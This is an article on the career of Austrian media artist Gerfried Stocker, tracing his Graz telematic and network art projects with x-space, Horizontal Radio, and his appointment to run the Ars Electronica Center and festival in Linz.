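# Gerfried Stocker's career: from media artist and x-space to director of Ars Electronica

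## Training, music and first cultural posts in Graz

Gerfried Stocker (born 1964) is an Austrian telecommunications engineer, musician and media artist. Since 1995 he has been artistic director of Ars Electronica in Linz, one of the best-known institutions for media art. Before that, he trained as an engineer, composed music and organised network projects in Graz. His career shows how work that artists once did over telephone lines became part of a museum, a prize and a large festival.

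Media art, which includes video, computer music and interactive installations, uses electronic or digital media as its material and often as its subject. In Paterno and Stocker's interview *Wir leben in einer Zeitenwende* (2022), Stocker said media art was less than a century old, depending on where one sets the start. Telematic art links distant places through telecommunications so that people in each place can interact in real time. A telephone call can be a work of telematic art if an artist sets it up as one, and some Austrian works consisted of little more than a call.

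Ars Electronica began as a festival in 1979. According to Andreas J. Hirsch, in *Creating the Future* (2019), its three founders were a musician, a television director and a scientist who also wrote science fiction. The Upper Austrian studio of the ORF, the Austrian public broadcaster, co-founded the festival. In 1987 the Prix Ars Electronica, a competition for electronic art, began under the ORF's management. Hirsch reports that the festival had more than 100,000 visitors a year by 2019. This is an in-house figure, since Ars Electronica published the book and Stocker co-edited it.

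The ORF also had a radio art programme, Kunstradio, which Heidi Grundmann founded and directed. It went on air in December 1987. Grundmann recalls in *The Familie Auer* (1997) that it started as a weekly slot on the ORF's cultural channel and quickly grew to include symposia, installations linked by radio, and live network projects. Kunstradio attracted artists because it gave them access to public radio's equipment, expertise and airtime.

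At Ars Electronica in 1982, the artist Robert Adrian linked artists in 16 cities on three continents in a project called "The World in 24 Hours", which ran from noon on 27 September to noon the next day. According to *Doubts and Other Virtues* (Grundmann, 1993), a lecture on telecommunications art in Austria, the group in the lobby of the ORF's Linz studio called each place when it was noon there, and the two ends exchanged works, improvisations and information. They could use any medium that ran on a telephone line: voice, fax, a shared computer conference, and slow-scan television, which sends still pictures one after another. Adrian says in mur.at's *Art and Telecommunication* that he was invited by Christine Schöpf of Ars Electronica, who had watched him give a fax performance in a Vienna bar the year before. Schöpf later shared the artistic direction of the festival with Stocker.

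### What the short biographies record

Most of what is recorded about Stocker's early years comes from biographical notes about a paragraph long. The most informative on his youth is *Stocker, Gerfried*, an entry in Austria-Forum, an online encyclopedia of Austria. According to the entry, he was born on 26 January 1964 in Möschitzgraben, in the municipality of St. Peter ob Judenburg in Styria, the province whose capital is Graz. He completed training in audio engineering and telecommunications, and from 1984 he worked as a media artist and as a composer for films and theatre productions. The entry also lists "W. Schwab" among the artists he collaborated with, very likely Werner Schwab, the Graz playwright who quickly became successful in the early 1990s and died in 1994.

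The entry names no film, play or score, and doesn't specify that the work with Schwab was music. The lists of works in other biographies start too late to help. The list in European Forum Alpbach's *Gerfried Stocker* opens with the 1992 world's fair in Seville, and the broadcasts in Kunstradio's *Gerfried Stocker* begin in January 1990. The only evidence for Stocker's film and theatre music is therefore one sentence in one reference work. There is no particular reason to doubt it, but it doesn't indicate how much he wrote or for whom.

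Kunstradio and Alpbach both describe Stocker as a graduate of the "Institute for Telecommunication Engineering and Electronics in Graz", but neither says whether this was part of a university or a technical secondary school. Ars Electronica's *Gerfried Stocker* (2010), the German version of his official biography, calls him an "Ingenieur der Nachrichtentechnik", an engineer of telecommunications. In Austria, a university graduate in engineering traditionally holds the title Diplom-Ingenieur, while a plain Ingenieur has usually finished a higher technical school, a five-year secondary college, and then worked in the trade. Stocker may therefore have attended a college of that kind rather than a university, but this is a guess based on one word, which people also use loosely for an occupation.

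A third version comes from Mark Tribe, founder of the net art platform Rhizome, who interviewed Stocker in Linz in September 1999. In the introduction to *Burning Under the Fingernails* (1999), Tribe writes that Stocker was educated in engineering (communications and computers) and musical composition. The official biography mentions neither computers nor composition. Tribe's account is also the only one that hints at what Stocker wanted from the combination. It says he was interested in using computers both to make music and to find new ways of presenting it in public spaces such as parks, and that he then moved on to networks. The musical training fits well with Austria-Forum's description of him as a composer for film and theatre, and Tribe's account deserves some weight because he had just spoken to Stocker.

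Most of the rival biographies of Stocker are versions of a single text, so their number is weak evidence against a differing account. They describe x-space, the group Stocker founded with Horst Hörtner, as "a team for the realization of interdisciplinary projects". The same phrase appears in Alpbach's biography, in *Gerfried Stocker* on the arts wiki Monoskop, in *Gerfried Stocker* from the Barcelona cultural centre CCCB, and in Ars Electronica's festival biography, *Gerfried Stocker / A*. Kunstradio has almost the same sentence, and Salzburger Festspiele's *Gerfried Stocker* credits Ars Electronica as its source.

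Ars Electronica's *Gerfried Stocker* (2018) describes Stocker as an "electronic engineer". SIGGRAPH's *Gerfried Stocker*, on the computer graphics association's history site, describes him as a "telecommunications engineer", and the Salzburg programme has "engineer for communication technology". These are probably three translations of one German phrase rather than three different qualifications. Ten biographies of this sort that agree provide little more evidence than one.

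That leaves Austria-Forum, the official text and Tribe as more or less separate sources for the years before x-space. They differ most on when Stocker started. Austria-Forum dates his work as an artist from 1984, the year he turned twenty, while the official text dates his work as an independent artist from 1990. Both can be true, since "independent" suggests that he gave up a job or a course of study in 1990, and someone may compose for the theatre for years before making a living from it.

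Kunstradio's list of broadcasts slightly supports the earlier date. Its first item is a programme of 11 January 1990 called "Ich hör etwas, was du nicht hörst – Radio in der Kunst" ("I hear something you don't hear: radio in art"). There is no record of what Stocker contributed to it, but his place in a national radio programme so early in the year makes it likely that he was already active before 1990. The same two sources also disagree by a year on the founding of x-space, which Austria-Forum puts in 1990 and the official text in 1991.

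Stocker's mixture of trades fit the way art was being made with technology in Austria at the time. Collaboration between technicians and artists, sometimes as co-authors, was one of the main ways of producing such work, and Grundmann (2000), in *Ein anderer Raum*, argues that it produced a new type, the "Künstler-Ingenieur" or artist-engineer. She adds that sound engineers and artists began to work together continuously inside the ORF only at the end of the 1980s. Stocker had training in both fields and arrived just as the broadcaster was opening to this kind of collaboration.

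### Graz before ZERO

Graz already had a history of telematic art when Stocker was starting out. In her 1993 lecture, Grundmann describes a work by the artist Fedo Ertl, who discovered that builders had used bricks from the city's destroyed synagogue in the wall of a garage. In 1983 he stripped away a vertical band of stucco to expose them as a memorial. Two years later, as part of a project that the Graz artist Richard Kriesche conceived and organised, Ertl connected the car park beside the wall by telephone to the Municipal Art Gallery in Los Angeles. A Professor Bader, who had emigrated from Graz, sat on the stage there, surrounded by pictures of the city before and after the pogrom of November 1938. People in the car park asked him questions and heard his answers over loudspeakers, and Austrian radio later broadcast the recording.

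In such a work, the artist creates the situation but does not control what happens in it. Grundmann stresses this because it also explains why so little of the art survives. Each participant has only a part of the event, and a recording for radio tidies up what people on the spot found confusing. She also acknowledges the practical obstacles. Telephone costs had not fallen as artists expected, independent artists could hardly get into the university networks, and the Austrian postal monopoly held up projects for years. For their first computer conferences, around 1980, artists had depended on a commercial company, I. P. Sharp, which let them use its host computer in Toronto without charge. By 1993 personal computers and private networks had made that arrangement obsolete, and artists could run their own network.

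### The Steirische Kulturinitiative and ZERO

According to Monoskop, Stocker was responsible for the programme of the Steirische Kulturinitiative, a Styrian cultural organisation, in 1992 and 1993. The other copies of the official biography lack this line, but library records make it credible. Deutsche Digitale Bibliothek's *Steirische Kulturinitiative* lists a volume, edited by Stocker and published in Graz in 1993, that documents the "network and telecommunications art projects" the organisation ran in 1992/93 under the title "ZERO – The Art of Being Everywhere". ZERO was thus a programme of several projects. Network art was only part of the Kulturinitiative's work, as the same catalogue also lists a volume of symposium papers on whether culture creates jobs.

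Grundmann again gives the best description of the network itself, ZEROnet, which she classes as "post-traditional" art. It had no author and nobody controlled it, it produced no objects and nothing to consume, and anyone could use it just for fun. She considers it important that artists operated it, but adds that this did not make everything that happened in it noble art. She distinguishes it from the telematic concerts that Stocker and his colleagues were giving in the same period, where musicians in several cities played together and the public could sit and listen as usual. ZEROnet belonged with the open workshops in the line of "The World in 24 Hours", where people who did not take part had very little to look at.

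Grundmann's account omits the engineering, so it remains unclear which machines and lines ZEROnet used. She was also a participant, as she was broadcasting Stocker's work on Kunstradio by then, and she acknowledged that her lecture drew on projects she had known as commentator, organiser or curator, or as the partner of one of the artists.

In the summer of 1992 the artists' group Van Gogh TV ran "Piazza virtuale", a television project at documenta 9, the large exhibition of contemporary art in Kassel. The group broadcast daily for a hundred days on the channel 3sat, and viewers could join the programme by telephone, fax or online. *Van Gogh TV's "Piazza Virtuale"*, a preliminary case study, describes the project as a temporary "virtual community" that anticipated those of the web. Small studios in other cities, called Piazzettas, supplied parts of the programme. A list from Hochschule Mainz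 (2018), a university of applied sciences, includes more than two dozen of them, from Ljubljana and Riga to Nagoya, and names Gerfried Stocker as the contact for Graz.

Graz mostly worked with Vienna, where the artists' group Pyramedia had set up its studio in the Kunsthalle Exnergasse. According to Hochschule Mainz's *Piazzetta Vienna & Graz*, the Graz side was run by "ZERO.net", here the name of a media art collective rather than a public network. The two cities shared a split screen, which each filled with computer graphics, photographs, still images and animations. They also made music with the audience at home, whose telephone signals controlled synthesizers in Kassel, Germany. Kunstradio later rebroadcast the composition.

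mica - music austria's database entry *Piazetta Graz/Wien* credits Josef Gründler, not Stocker, as composer of the 1992 "network café". It lists Van Gogh TV, Pyramedia and "SKI", presumably the Steirische Kulturinitiative, as co-producers. Gründler, usually called Seppo, was a self-taught musician born in Graz in 1956. According to mica - music austria's *Gründler Josef*, he took a doctorate in medicine in 1989, programmed medical databases for a living until 1992, and did computer and music programming for Kriesche from 1988. Through him ZERO had a direct tie to the older Graz telematic scene. It seems fairly clear from these entries that Gründler made the music, the Kulturinitiative helped to produce it, and Stocker, who ran the Kulturinitiative's programme, was responsible for the Graz side.

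Stocker told Tribe in 1999 that a media artist had to be a technician, organizer and promoter at once. He also distinguished art as a sensory or formal experience from art that takes up new technologies because their social impact needs attention, and said that as an artist he had taken the second approach. ZEROnet, which had no objects and no author, is close to an extreme example of that approach.

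The ZERO volume included theoretical texts on the practice, among them *Aspekte einer Ästhetik der Telekommunikation* (1993), an essay on the aesthetics of telecommunications by Eduardo Kac, an artist then teaching in Chicago. An English text by Kac (1992), apparently a version of the same essay, places telecommunications art at the end of a long process in which the art object loses its material form, begun by Marcel Duchamp and continued by conceptual artists such as Joseph Kosuth. Kac argues that conceptual art still had an artist with an idea, whereas in a network both the object and the artists are absent, leaving only the relationships and interactions between the members to judge. Grundmann's description of ZEROnet is close to this, although she was writing about a working system and Kac about a whole kind of art. The publications listed in Stocker's Alpbach biography begin with the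 Ars Electronica catalogues of 1996 and omit the ZERO volume, which he edited.

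## x-space and the network works, 1990 to 1995

Stocker made most of the art credited to him in the five years before he took over Ars Electronica. He made much of it with Horst Hörtner as x-space, a Graz group that built interactive installations, robots and network performances. Grundmann and Stocker (1995) date the group to 1991 in *Horizontal radio a telematic radio network project*, a paper for the electronic art symposium ISEA, as do most biographies. Their date has some credibility because x-space was still active when they wrote the paper. Austria-Forum gives 1990, probably because it counts from Stocker and Hörtner's first large installation, finished that year, rather than from when they adopted the name.

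The biography in the ISEA paper describes a team of artists and engineers and names seven people besides Stocker, but not Hörtner: Fuchs, Hess, Maierhofer, Reinisch, Schitter, Schmiederer and Szylagi. In a 2004 essay for an Ars Electronica catalogue, Heidi Grundmann of Kunstradio lists only three members, Stocker, Hörtner and Martin Schitter. Perhaps these three were the core of a larger group. The ISEA list gives surnames without roles, so it doesn't show who programmed, built or produced.

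### Installations

Between 1990 and 1992 Hörtner and Stocker built three large walk-in sound sculptures. They describe them as one cycle in *Ein Ohr allein ist noch kein Wesen* (1993; roughly, "an ear alone is not yet a being"). The Seilraum, or rope room, of 1990 was a kind of giant harp that took up 200 square metres of the Galerie Lang in Graz. Anyone who touched part of it, even by accident, became a player.

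The Klangsee (sound lake) followed in 1991, outdoors at the Styrian Exhibition. It was a metallic pond with sensors that detected people walking over it. A computer played sounds in response to their steps, ranging from feet in water to piano keys.

For the 1992 world's fair in Seville, the artists installed the Klangstäbe (sound poles) in front of the Austrian pavilion. Visitors set the poles vibrating, and the vibrations served only as input for a computer program that evaluated the data and selected which sounds and noises to play. Eventually the poles could also respond to one another, and the artists came to treat the rules behind the responses as a toy in their own right.

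The work EPROM runs without a visitor. An EPROM is a memory chip that keeps its contents without power until ultraviolet light erases them through a small window, which users normally cover. According to Stocker in *Eprom*, the work stores a digital close-up photograph of a silicon memory chip on an EPROM. A computer continuously reads the EPROM and displays the picture on a monitor. The EPROM sits uncovered in front of the screen, so the light of the picture gradually destroys the data and the picture decays.

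Stocker does not say in his statement how long the decay takes. Ordinary room lighting takes years to erase such a chip, and a monitor emits very little ultraviolet light, so visitors may have imagined the decay more than watched it. The subtitle, "The Aesthetics of Disappearance", is also the title of a 1980 book by Paul Virilio, a French theorist of speed and technology.

Winke Winke (1994), whose name is German baby talk for waving goodbye, transmits text by marine semaphore, the code in which sailors spell words with the position of their arms. In *Winke Winke*, Stocker and Hörtner describe a terminal in a public place where people type messages, which can also come in by modem. A robot above the roofs of the city signals each letter, and a video camera with a powerful telephoto lens films it from a tall building in a neighbouring town. A second computer analyses the robot's movements,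 recognises the signs and displays the letters on a screen.

The artists wanted to slow digital communication down until people could see the work of translation in it. They took the idea from the optical telegraph network that the French state opened in 1794, whose supporters later fought the electric telegraph. In their view, the arguments from that dispute have shaped the discussion of open media ever since, which is a broad claim to base on one dispute. Even without it, the installation makes the more modest point that semaphore was a digital code, with one fixed position for each letter, long before anyone sent it through a computer.

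### Concerts between cities

The Seville installation also served as a concert instrument. mica - music austria's *Puente Telefonico* lists a 45-minute live concert in 1992 over a data line between Seville and Vienna. The concert used "the sound sculpture by x-space", almost certainly the Klangstäbe. Josef Klammer and the Graz musician Seppo Gründler composed the work, and Kunstradio broadcast it on 6 August.

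The poles were also linked to Italy. Paci Dalò writes in *LADA*, a history of the radio art festival he ran in Rimini, that the 1992 audience could connect to the Seville installation for two days through Gründler's "Big Net Jam", a part of ZERO. Anyone with a computer and a modem could download musical control data from FidoNet, a network of privately run mailbox computers, play it on a synthesizer, change it and send it back for others to change again.

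Chip Radio, also from 1992, linked musicians in three ORF studios, in Salzburg, Innsbruck and Dornbirn. The three lobbies were architecturally identical, and the artists used the existing data and audio lines to treat them as one room. Ars Electronica's *Chip Radio* sets out what each of the three did:

- Mia Zabelka's body movements or playing produced control data for electronic instruments, and these left graphic traces on video monitors as they passed through the network.
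- Stocker wore a dataglove, which turns movements of the hand into data, and with it played an acoustic instrument in another city.
- Andres Bosshard placed microphones so that each studio also received the acoustics of the other two.

The description doesn't name Stocker's distant instrument. It may be one of those listed in mica - music austria's *Chip Radio*, which include a violin robot and what appear to be a marimba and kettledrums for remote playing. *Chip Radio* also names Zabelka alone as composer and dates the premiere to 19 September 1992, while Kunstradio's list of broadcasts gives 1 October. 1 October was a Thursday, as were Kunstradio's other dates for Stocker in 1990 and 1992, while 19 September was a Saturday. Both dates could be right if the concert took place in September and a programme followed in the regular slot, but the Ars Electronica text calls the transmission live.

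These credits name Zabelka or Klammer and Gründler because a music database has to list a composer. Stocker usually contributed the connection between the players, which a composer's credit doesn't cover.

Stocker also performed, playing datagloves in "La lunga notte", a 1993 concert between Rimini, Innsbruck, Cologne and Jerusalem. Hörtner used another interactive computer system. The Israeli poet Yehuda Amichai and the Palestinian poet Samih al-Qasim took part from the Jerusalem studio. Paci Dalò recalls that the radio line from Jerusalem failed and a telephone connection replaced it. The organisers found the poor sound more moving than a clean signal because it let listeners feel the distance.

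The next work, realtime, added television. It connected the ORF studios in Innsbruck, Linz and Graz, and Kunstradio broadcast it on 1 December 1993, at the same time as a television programme. Ars Electronica's *realtime* (1994) explains that the artists composed for three channels, two from stereo radio and one from television, and asked the audience to switch on both sets at once. People with only a radio or only a television got a different version, which the artists regarded as equally valid.

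Planning took more than six months, but the team had only three days to set up in the studios. Television technicians arranged twelve camera positions while sound technicians helped Bosshard tune the rooms. Stocker, Hörtner and Schitter connected the body interfaces and robot instruments to the network. They worked almost around the clock, exchanging and rewriting software by modem, and could always see and hear colleagues in the other cities. Stocker's account suggests that the preparation was as much a telematic event as the concert. He wrote that none of them had ever spent so long in a virtual space of that kind.

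State of Transition was broadcast on 10 November 1994, after an installation of the same name had opened at the Neue Galerie Graz in May. basis wien's *Information*, an archive entry, lists the work as an event of the gallery and Kunstradio. According to mica - music austria's *State of Transition*, Norbert Math, Martin Breindl and Andrea Sodomka made the installation's sound part, in which five motion sensors controlled what came out of loudspeakers and a megaphone. The mica entry does not mention Stocker. The evidence for his role in the radio version is Kunstradio's list, and it is unclear how much that version used the installation.

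### The prizes

The Prix Ars Electronica gives a Golden Nica as its top award in each category, followed by distinctions and honorary mentions. In 1993 the interactive art jury gave thirteen honorary mentions. According to Ars Electronica's published jury statement, two went to works by Stocker: Chip Radio, with Bosshard and Zabelka, and the Klangsee, with Hörtner. The Klangsee entry covers the whole cycle of sound sculptures. Another mention went to Van Gogh TV's "Piazza virtuale", for which Stocker had been the contact in Graz.

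In 1994 realtime won a distinction, one rank higher. The credit went to Transit, an association for art in the electronic media whose president was Grundmann, rather than to the artists by name.

These awards are weaker evidence of outside recognition than they appear, because the ORF ran the competition, and both Chip Radio and realtime came from ORF studios and aired in an ORF programme. Still, the 1993 jury gave its Golden Nica to Knowbotic Research, a group from Cologne, and singled out telecommunications as a welcome development among the entries in general.

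### Horizontal Radio: the plan

Horizontal Radio, the largest of these works, ran for 24 hours from noon on 22 June 1995 as part of the Ars Electronica festival. Ars Electronica's *Horizontal Radio* (1995), a catalogue text printed beforehand, lists Stocker and Grundmann as planners and coordinators. Kunstradio's *horizontal radio*, the project's website, lists only Stocker and x-space as coordinators. Kunstradio's *Horizontal Radio* (1995), an entry for the evening broadcast in Austria, lists Stocker as project leader and Grundmann as one of two presenters.

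Grundmann's part was probably larger than the last two credits suggest. She chaired Ars Acustica, the radio art group of the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), and the project depended on the goodwill of the EBU's public broadcasters. In her 2004 essay, she writes that earlier artist-engineers such as Max Neuhaus had used the same method of making allies inside radio stations and then using the transmission equipment in ways the stations had not foreseen.

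The title refers to the usual arrangement of radio, in which a station sends downwards to listeners who cannot answer. In a horizontal arrangement, stations would exchange material with each other. The catalogue describes how this was to work.

The network was built on the EBU's permanent analogue lines, and the internet extended it to people beyond the reach of the transmitters. Satellites, short wave, ordinary telephone lines and ISDN, a digital telephone service, provided the remaining connections. Regional sub-networks relayed signals, so each station needed to connect only to the nearest one. Telephone lines cut off high frequencies and music lines don't, so listeners could partly tell from the sound quality where a contribution came from.

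The network had no ordinary programme schedule, and stations could stay connected for the full 24 hours, join for a while or break in briefly. A station that proposed a subject became the host of a "conference" and the temporary centre of the network until attention moved elsewhere.

The theme of migration applied to both people and sounds. Jocelyn Robert, a Canadian participant, imagined that every station would begin with the same text or idea, add to whatever arrived from the others and pass it on. Listeners would hear the distance in how the material changed as it passed through different cultures and equipment.

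According to the catalogue, Linz was not the centre. A station that dialled in would control the lines and the audio mix itself. The ORF studio in Linz would act as a monitor, with an installation in the foyer that showed which stations were active and turned the data traffic into sound. The studio would also store material temporarily to bridge the gap between real-time radio and the internet, which people use whenever they like.

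The 24-hour format deliberately referred to Robert Adrian's "The World in 24 Hours" of 1982. Adrian took part in 1995, as did the Budapest group Artpool, which had joined his telephone concert between East and West in 1983. The catalogue repeats the critic Reinhard Braun's view of the 1982 work that the composition of such a project is already the work of art and whatever people fax to each other is not. The main change was in the network's structure, since the cities were now to call Linz, or one another, when they wanted to. Public radio also gave the exchange an audience that telephone art had mostly lacked.

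### Horizontal Radio: what happened

In the reports they sent in afterwards, participants describe things going much less smoothly. The Finnish group ProTon had planned to cut up the programme coming out of Linz and send it back. In *Report from Finland*, Waligorska and Siren write that the ISDN connection with Linz failed in tests a week beforehand and again the day before. The connection with Berlin failed too, although both ends used the same standard. Because London had already ordered a conventional music line from Helsinki, the pieces for Berlin travelled through London and Linz. ISDN to Madrid worked in one direction only.

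It was also Midsummer Eve. Finnish listeners were leaving for their summer cottages, the radio channels were full of traffic announcements, and the receiving station had too few engineers to pick up the short-wave signal. That left only a back-up tape of preliminary recordings by the participating artists, which arrived almost too late and with numbers that did not match the list. ProTon's package still contained ten pieces. One of them, "ProTon Cooks Horizontal Soup", was made entirely from the tape.

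The studio in Israel received Moscow, Hungary, the BBC and Austria, but the team could not tell who was broadcasting or whether the sound was live. According to the report on Kunstradio's site, the studio's own signal stopped somewhere near Paris. Several times the musicians got their cue, started to play and reached nobody abroad. The team considered the evening a "flop" as a radio exchange, but the musicians carried on and the local audience responded enthusiastically.

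Dmitriy Nikolaev wrote to Kunstradio that he had intended Moscow's contribution to be a soundscape made with six microphones around the city. But 22 June was a day of mourning for victims of the fighting in Chechnya, and within a day he replaced the soundscape with a requiem of about ten minutes. He combined Chechen and Russian songs, news of the hostage crisis in Budyonnovsk, and live lines from an Orthodox church and a mosque. The mosque had no service at that hour, so a worshipper agreed to read prayers. Of all the contributions on record, this one probably made the most use of the freedom that the plan gave each station.

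The stations decided for themselves what to contribute, as planned, but the reports also show that Linz was much closer to a centre for the sound traffic than the catalogue had promised. Hank Bull and two colleagues in Vancouver joined a group improvisation with a speaker-phone, a wind machine and other old radio sound effects. In *Horizontal Radio Participation*, Bull (1995) describes the result as "sometimes beautiful, sometimes lost" and explains that the sounds from the various cities were mixed in Linz. The Finns called Linz a "diffusion center", and Grundmann wrote in 2004 of a "hub" that the x-space artists conceived and helped to run.

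### How large it was

The catalogue's heading gives 22 radio stations. Its list of participants has 25 entries, but three are departments of the ORF, two are BBC programmes and two belong to the Finnish broadcaster YLE, so the total depends on what counts as a station. Kunstradio's project page, *Horizontal Radio*, gives "over 20" stations and over 100 artists. Kunstradio's fuller summary, written after the event, lists 14 national public networks on 24 channels, at least ten independent stations, some pirate stations, and well over 200 artists.

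If the independents are counted in addition to the 24 channels, there were at least 34 outlets. Artpool's *Horizontal Radio 1995* (2025), an anniversary post, gives 30 channels and more than 200 artists in 16 countries. *Horizontal Radio*, an event announcement from the Berlin cultural centre Haus der Kulturen der Welt (HKW), again gives more than twenty stations and more than 200 artists. These figures mostly measure different things and need not contradict each other.

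A total of more than 200 artists is plausible. The catalogue lists just under ninety names, but several of them are groups, and the planners could not have known all the artists in advance because the stations chose their own. However, the total comes from the organisers' own count, and later sources may only be repeating it.

The list of places also changed. The catalogue includes Denver, New York and Tel Aviv, while the later summary omits them and adds Edmonton and Hobart. The catalogue announced a 24-hour connection for the Mediterranean, but Paci Dalò, who took part, remembers eight hours of live broadcasting from three Italian national channels and several independent stations. Kunstradio's "audience of millions" is the least useful figure, because the potential audience of 300 million advertised by the Russian broadcaster is a measure of its transmitters' reach, and Kunstradio lists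 the number of hours broadcast as "unknown".

Kunstradio received more than 100 digital audio cassettes of documentation, which the musician Rupert Huber edited, along with some other tapes, into a double CD. According to Artpool, the Ars Acustica group met in Budapest in December 1995 and commissioned Robert and the Hungarian artist János Sugár to develop a successor, "Rivers & Bridges". Paci Dalò later wrote that projects like Horizontal Radio could no longer exist because the people and the public broadcasters had changed, even though the technology had become available to everyone at home. Stocker had by then moved to Linz. Kunstradio's list of his broadcasts ends with the programme "Taxis" on 12 October 1995, although the biography above it mentions a post he took up in 1996.

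## The 1995 appointment and the building of the Center and Futurelab

The fullest account of how Stocker came to run Ars Electronica is an insider's history that Hirsch wrote for its fortieth anniversary. Stocker edited the book with Diethard Schwarzmair, who was commercial director from 2009 to 2020, according to a press release from Ars Electronica (2020), so both editors were running the organisation when the book came out. Hirsch had worked with Ars Electronica since 1996 as a consultant, curator and juror, and he put together the team that designed the café on the top floor of the first Center.

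The events of 1995 ended a rivalry between the festival's two organisers, the ORF and LIVA, the Linz events company that ran the Brucknerhaus concert hall, and LIVA lost the festival. Another, less obvious problem is that Hirsch interviewed Stocker and Hörtner for the book but quotes neither of the two men who resigned on their reasons.

Hirsch's dates are mostly accurate. The best check on them is *Ars Electronica 79–99*, an anniversary volume by Leopoldseder, Schöpf and Stocker (1999). It also comes from inside the organisation, but it reprints texts written at the time by Hannes Leopoldseder, then head of the ORF's Upper Austrian studio and a co-founder of the festival. Hirsch is weaker on the quality of the results, and the 1996 press is more useful for judging it.

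### The plan before Stocker

In 1991 Leopoldseder heard about a public building site in Linz whose use was undecided. It lay at the northern end of the Nibelungenbrücke, which crosses the Danube from the main square. The architects Klaus Leitner and Walter Michl had won a competition for the area in 1988, and most people expected the city's art museum to keep its graphics collection there. That October, Leopoldseder showed a first draft for an "Ars Electronica Center" to the mayor, Franz Dobusch, and the city's cultural director, Siegbert Janko.

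ART+COM, a Berlin organisation specialising in computer-aided design, then turned the idea into pictures. Leopoldseder showed them to councillors, parties and local businesses with a slide projector, and left people a small album of them. One politician told him the next day that the album had so excited his daughter that he simply had to vote in favour. The plans included a computer model of the city and a "Datarium", a room for 3D simulations. Hirsch concedes that the plans contained rather little about art and a lot about benefits to the regional economy.

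The city council approved the project on 19 March 1992. Leopoldseder gave the same date in a text from that year, adding that the Prix jury began its meetings that day. In a 1996 text, he recalled a hearing with five competing ideas. The English version of the 1996 text dates his proposal to 1991 and the German version to 1992, perhaps because a more detailed proposal followed the October draft.

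Construction began in 1993. By June 1995 the building was far enough along for visitors. The festival programme, Ars Electronica's *@rs electronica 95* (1995), lists the exhibition of Prix winners there from 20 to 25 June. The site, building, name and basic idea were in place before Stocker arrived.

### The tender and the resignations

The post of artistic director of the Center was advertised, and Christine Schöpf of the ORF encouraged Stocker to apply. She knew him from realtime and Horizontal Radio, and both had worked with Robert Adrian and Heidi Grundmann.

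Hirsch doesn't name the other applicants or the people who chose among them, so there is no way to tell how strong the competition was. The ORF had worked with Stocker for years, and Schöpf would soon direct the festival with him, so he was hardly an outsider. But his record also made him a plausible choice. The Center needed someone who understood the machines and could get people in many places to work together, and Horizontal Radio had required both. Hirsch says Stocker was "just 30" at his appointment, but according to the birth date in Austria-Forum, he had turned 31 in January 1995.

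The job covered only the Center at first. The festival had its own artistic director, the artist and theorist Peter Weibel. Ars Electronica's obituary, *Peter Weibel 1944–2023* (2023), dates his work as artistic adviser from 1986 and his directorship from 1992 to 1995. At the end of the June 1995 festival, just before Stocker's official appointment, Weibel and Karl Gerbel, the director of LIVA, called a press briefing to announce that they were both stepping down and that Ars Electronica in its previous form was over. The city had told Gerbel that the festival budget would move from the Brucknerhaus to the new Center.

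The Ars Electronica catalogue (1995) lists Gerbel, Leopoldseder and Weibel as the three board members. Gerbel and Weibel were now leaving, while Leopoldseder, who had proposed the Center, remained. He soon persuaded the decision makers that the Center could also run the festival, and Stocker's post grew to include it. The ORF continued to run the Prix.

According to Hirsch, the briefing left journalists without a clear idea of what was happening. But Weibel and Gerbel were largely right, since the next festival had a different organiser, different directors and a new production team, and could no longer use the Brucknerhaus. *Historischer Überblick*, an overview in Ars Electronica's own archive, also notes a change of format in 1996. From Weibel's point of view, the city had moved his programme's money to an institution that his rivals had designed.

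The two camps had argued about content for years. Some critics thought Weibel and the LIVA team leaned too far towards the avant-garde, overloaded the symposia and catalogues with theory, and put Weibel's own art in the programme. Some thought Leopoldseder and Schöpf preferred popular computer art and spectacle to artistic substance. Hirsch reports both complaints and finds merit in both teams.

Leopoldseder still credited Weibel in the 1996 Ars Electronica catalogue, describing his philosophical and artistic direction as part of the festival's renewal in 1986/87. Weibel also contributed an essay to the 1999 anniversary volume, so any bitterness did not end all contact.

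According to Kunstradio's biography, Stocker began working at the Center in 1995 and became co-director of the festival in 1996. Ars Electronica's *Impressum* (1996), the imprint of the next catalogue, lists him as managing director of the Center's company and names him and Schöpf as the festival's two directors. Hirsch therefore overstates Stocker's position in writing that the new structure gave Ars Electronica one artistic director for the entire programme. The usual phrase "artistic director since 1995" conflates the two posts.

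### What Stocker changed in the Center

Stocker moved from Graz to Linz in the summer of 1995, about a year before the Center opened. By then plans and contracts covered most of the contents, the interior and the equipment. Hirsch nevertheless writes that Stocker redesigned almost every part of the Center. This seems too generous, even on Hirsch's own evidence, because the CAVE, the model city and the emphasis on interactivity and networks all came from the earlier plans. The changes Hirsch documents concern how visitors would deal with the technology.

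The interior architect, Rainer Verbizh, wanted to package the hardware as attractively as possible, knowing that new machines would soon replace it. Stocker wanted to show what people could do with technology, without hiding it or making a mystery of it. They argued a good deal before settling on a design for the interior.

Stocker also planned from the start for staff to mediate between visitors and the machines. Peter Rebernik, a former director of the Technical Museum in Vienna, came up with the name "Infotrainers". Infotrainers gave tours, helped individual visitors use the installations, and talked with them about the questions the installations raised. In 1996 many visitors had never used the internet, let alone a head-mounted display, so they were a practical necessity as much as an educational idea.

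The Center had no collection and no duty to preserve what it showed. Stocker insisted that it was not a museum in the ordinary sense, although its name included "Museum of the Future". Its technicians would keep changing the installations and replacing the equipment. The Center did present some history, through a terminal that gave visitors access to videos from earlier festivals.

When the Center opened on 2 September 1996, one of the first things visitors saw was the Telegarden by the American artist Ken Goldberg. It was a small real garden with a robot arm in the middle. People anywhere could use a web page to make the arm water the plants, and after a hundred logins they could also plant seeds. About 10,000 people took part. Nearby, visitors put on a suit and a head-mounted display and hung in the air to "fly" over Linz in a simulator called Humphrey. Upstairs they could ride a stationary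 bicycle through a virtual city or play the mayor in a simulation based on the administration's real data. Many young people bought an annual pass just to go online after school.

The main attraction was the CAVE in the basement, a cube with three-metre sides where projectors threw 3D images onto three walls and the floor. A small group entered wearing shutter glasses, and one of them held the controller. Dan Sandin and Thomas DeFanti's laboratory at the University of Illinois at Chicago had developed the CAVE and first shown it in 1992. Hirsch describes the Linz installation as the first outside the United States and the first anywhere to be open continuously to the public.

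Computing was the expensive part, because the images had to change instantly as people moved. The machines came from Silicon Graphics in California. Peter Schöber, the Center's marketing manager, then in his mid-twenties, talked the company into an 80 per cent discount. Hirsch gives neither the list price nor the final bill, so it is unclear how much public money the CAVE still cost. Silicon Graphics remained a sponsor and is listed among the supporters in the 1999 volume.

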